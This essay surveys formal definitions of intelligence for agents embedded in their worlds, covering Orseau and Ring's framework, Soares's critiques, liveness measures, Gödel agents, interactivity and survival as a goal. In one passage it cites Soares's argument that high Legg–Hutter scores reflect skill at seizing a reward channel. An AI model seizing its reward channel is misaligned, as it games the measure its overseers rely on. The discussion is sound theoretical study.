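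Suppose the square measures 8 × 8 cells, the heart is a 2 × 2 block that never changes if nothing touches it, and the designer counts the next 100 steps equally. The prior gives probability 0.7 to empty surroundings, 0.2 to a glider from the north-east and 0.1 to a glider from the south-west. Either glider would destroy an undefended heart after 20 steps. Suppose also that the square has room for one eater, a small Life pattern that absorbs a glider and then recovers its shape.

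| Initial pattern | Expected steps that the heart survives |
|---|---|
| Heart alone | 0.7 × 100 + 0.3 × 20 = 76 |
| Heart with an eater to the south-west | 0.8 × 100 + 0.2 × 20 = 84 |
| Heart with an eater to the north-east | 0.9 × 100 + 0.1 × 20 = 92 |

The third pattern is the optimal agent, although it perceives nothing and has no plan. Life can simulate any computer, so the best pattern in a large enough square might contain a machine that detects gliders, learns where they come from and moves the heart out of their way. Unlike the survival agent of 2011, for which any change in its code counts as death, this agent can rebuild everything except its heart.

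### Who chooses, and where the agent ends

After the first step, the rules of the cellular automaton determine every state, including any that an onlooker would describe as the agent making a decision. Orseau and Ring therefore attribute genuine choice only to the processes that set the initial program, such as its programmers. In the example, whoever placed the eater decided to guard the north-east.

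But the programmers are part of the environment too, so the agent is a product of the world's initial conditions. One could ask which environments would most probably have produced a given agent. One could not ask this in the older theory, which assumed that the agent existed at step 1.

The framework also avoids a puzzle about self-reference. An embedded agent changes the world by calculating what its actions will do, so a complete calculation would have to include itself. Orseau and Ring rank initial programs by their results instead of specifying how an agent should handle this. The highest-ranked program will reason about itself exactly as much as is worthwhile in its environment.

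The agent's boundary, like its power to choose, is not guaranteed to last. At the start, the $\tilde l$ bits of $\pi_1$ define the agent. Soon afterwards, the heart may have drifted away from its original cells, and debris from outside may have become part of the machinery that protects it. Orseau and Ring point out that $\pi_t$ is by then just the part of the environment that the utility function evaluates. That part could be the whole grid, and the utility function could count live cells everywhere. The equation would still give every initial pattern a value, but the value would not depend on which cells belong to the agent or whether the agent is alive.

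### What the definition takes for granted

Soares (2015), in *Formalizing Two Problems of Realistic World-Models*, objects that Orseau and Ring's definition requires someone to supply $\rho$, a distribution that already describes the designer's beliefs about the world. The definition therefore does little to explain how an agent inside a world should learn what that world is like. Orseau and Ring partly concede this and write that they "greatly lack insight into" $\rho$.

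According to Soares, a measure of intelligence for embedded agents needs a set of possible worlds, a way to score an agent in each, and a distribution over them. The Legg–Hutter measure has all three for agents outside the world. For embedded agents, even the set of worlds is difficult to specify, because most computable worlds do not contain the agent, and nobody has a satisfactory definition of what it means for a world to contain a given algorithm. Restricting the usual set of worlds doesn't help. An agent that considers only environments that run for at most $t$ steps per turn will itself need more than $t$ steps to consider them all. Any world that computes this agent therefore exceeds the limit, so the agent assigns probability zero to its own existence.

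Evaluating an action also requires knowing what would have happened if the agent had acted differently, but an agent that is part of a deterministic world could not have acted differently. Orseau and Ring's equation reduces this problem to the single question of what would follow if the programmers had installed different bits at the start. This seems a real advantage, but it may also be why the equation gives so little guidance to an agent that is already running.

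Soares also argues that a high Legg–Hutter score indicates skill at taking control of a reward channel. A space-time embedded utility function can instead refer to the state of the world. For example, it could measure how much diamond an agent makes by counting carbon atoms bonded to four other carbon atoms. The designer then has to find the atoms in a description of the universe, which is the same difficulty as with Hibbard's model-based utility functions.

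### Liveness

All these definitions need either a horizon function or a cap on total reward. Soares gives an example of how a fixed horizon can lead an agent to choose badly. Pressing a button gives a reward of −1 immediately, 10 after $m$ steps, and −100 one step after that. An agent that always looks exactly $m$ steps ahead misses the −100, expects a net reward of 9, and presses the button forever.

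In *Gödel Agents in a Scalable Synchronous Agent Framework*, Zimmermann, Henze and Cremers remove the horizon by replacing the goal with a repellor, something to avoid. The liveness of an action is the probability that the agent will avoid the repellor forever.

John Conway's game of the angel and the devil illustrates an endless goal. The angel jumps around an infinite board, and after each jump the devil deletes one square. The angel wins only if it never gets stuck. An angel that can move one square at a time always loses to a good devil, but mathematicians proved that an angel with a range of two can escape forever.

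Insurance provides an example with numbers. A company starts with capital $x$ and collects premiums at a constant rate $c$. Claims arrive at random at an average rate $\alpha$, with an average size of $1/\lambda$. If the sizes and the gaps between claims follow exponential distributions, and premiums exceed claims on average, the probability that the company is ever ruined is

$$\psi(x) = \frac{\alpha}{c\lambda}\; e^{(\alpha/c\, -\, \lambda)\,x}$$

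With $c = 0.2$, $\alpha = 0.5$, $\lambda = 5$ and a capital of 1, the risk of ruin is 4%, so liveness is 96%. Halving the capital lowers liveness to 86%, and doubling it raises liveness to 99.7%.

Maximising liveness does not always mean being cautious. In a simulation of 302 months, a company that kept its capital in cash was ruined in month 273, while one that faced the same claims but invested in German shares survived. A single run proves little about shares, but the cash policy was bound to fail eventually because claims averaged 0.02 a month and premiums were 0.01.

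Zimmermann and colleagues then define a Gödel agent as the agent whose largest loss across environments is smallest, which is different from a Gödel machine. An agent's loss in an environment is the difference between its score and the best score that any agent in a given family achieves there. Agent and environment run simultaneously in this model, so thinking for too long lowers an agent's score.

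This definition uses the worst case, so it needs no weights for environments and no universal machine, and Leike and Hutter's objection does not apply. However, it depends on which environments are in the family. Suppose the family contains two environments in which the first action decides the agent's fate, and the action that guarantees survival in one guarantees ruin in the other. Every deterministic agent then has the maximum loss of 1 in one of them, and the best policy is to toss a coin. For a family as broad as Legg and Hutter's, the definition would therefore distinguish between hardly any agents.

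Liveness also fails to distinguish between agents in a world that is never completely safe. A risk of 1% per year and a risk of 50% per year both make ruin certain eventually, so both give a liveness of 0. An agent that is safe forever has no reason to prefer one action to another. Zimmermann and colleagues say that repellors should complement positive goals, not replace them.

### Interactivity

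A measure from 2025 returns to the cellular automaton but drops utility altogether. Lewandowski, Ramesh and colleagues (2025), in *The World Is Bigger! A Computationally-Embedded Perspective on the Big World Hypothesis*, treat an agent as a finite automaton inside a world like the Game of Life, where the same local rule governs every cell. Its behaviour $b$ is the sequence of its inputs and outputs. Interactivity is the amount by which the agent's past simplifies the description of its next $T$ steps:

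$$I_T = K(b_{\text{future}}) - K(b_{\text{future}} \mid b_{\text{past}})$$

An agent that always does the same thing scores about 0 because its future is already simple. An agent that tosses coins also scores about 0, because its past does not help to predict the next toss. A high score requires behaviour that is complex but follows from experience. The reference machine for $K$ is the world itself, so nobody outside the world chooses the machine, though the choice of world still affects the score.

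Lewandowski and colleagues prove that an agent's capacity limits its interactivity. A larger agent can score higher, but every agent is smaller than the world that contains it. They suggest that interactivity measures the capability for continual adaptation, and call this a thesis because it is speculative. The definition seems to allow a counterexample. A device that endlessly repeats the same 1,000 random bits learns nothing, but its interactivity over 1,000 steps is close to 1,000 bits, because its future is complex and can be predicted almost perfectly from its past.

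The version they implement excludes this device. It compares the prediction errors of a learner that keeps updating with those of a copy frozen at the present. An agent that stops learning scores 0, and so does one whose frozen copy already predicts everything. In their experiment, the agent observed only its own actions and had to keep producing behaviour that it could learn to predict but could not predict yet. Deep linear networks kept doing this, and did better with more layers. Networks with the standard ReLU nonlinearity collapsed into actions with no predictable structure.

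Both versions implicitly depend on the agent's survival. If a glider destroys the automaton, the debris will either settle into something simple or behave in ways that have little to do with the agent's past experience. In both cases, interactivity falls towards 0.

### Survival as intelligence, as a means or as a goal

Some definitions make survival part of intelligence. *Intelligence as Useful Structure* (2026) defines intelligence as a resource-bounded capacity to acquire and use internal structure, and the uses it counts include preserving "viable futures" and recovering from disturbances. *Evaluating Intelligence via Trial and Error* (2025) bases its test, the Survival Game, on natural selection, and measures intelligence by how few failures come before the first success. The analogy with natural selection fits a species better than an individual, because a population can lose many members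 before one finds a solution, while an agent that dies at its first failure cannot try again.

Survival itself is a poor score for intelligence because simple things are good at surviving. Legg and Hutter remark that if survival or number of offspring were the criterion, bacteria might be the most intelligent life on Earth. In an empty grid, the 2 × 2 block has a liveness of 100%, which no amount of intelligence could improve. Intelligence can also hurt survival, as in their game with the gun, where the player who reasons well dies.

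Orseau and Ring's framework separates the utility function from everything else, which suggests that survival is better placed there. Suppose one initial pattern protects itself and keeps 50 cells alive for 100 steps, while another destroys itself in a burst that leaves an average of 200 live cells over the same period. If utility depends on the heart, the first pattern is better. If utility counts live cells at each step, the second is better, with a total of 20,000 against 5,000, although nothing of the original agent is left. The world and the prior are the same in both cases. Survival is a goal only if the designer makes it one. Otherwise, it is useful only to the extent that the agent's later actions would add more utility than its destruction would.

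Survival can still be good evidence of intelligence if the dangers are varied enough. A single eater protects the heart from gliders that come from one direction. If threats could come from anywhere and in forms the designer had not foreseen, no fixed defence of the same size would last long, and a pattern that kept its heart intact would probably have to perceive, remember and predict. Such a test would measure intelligence mainly because its environments vary, as in Legg and Hutter's definition, and survival is just a convenient score.
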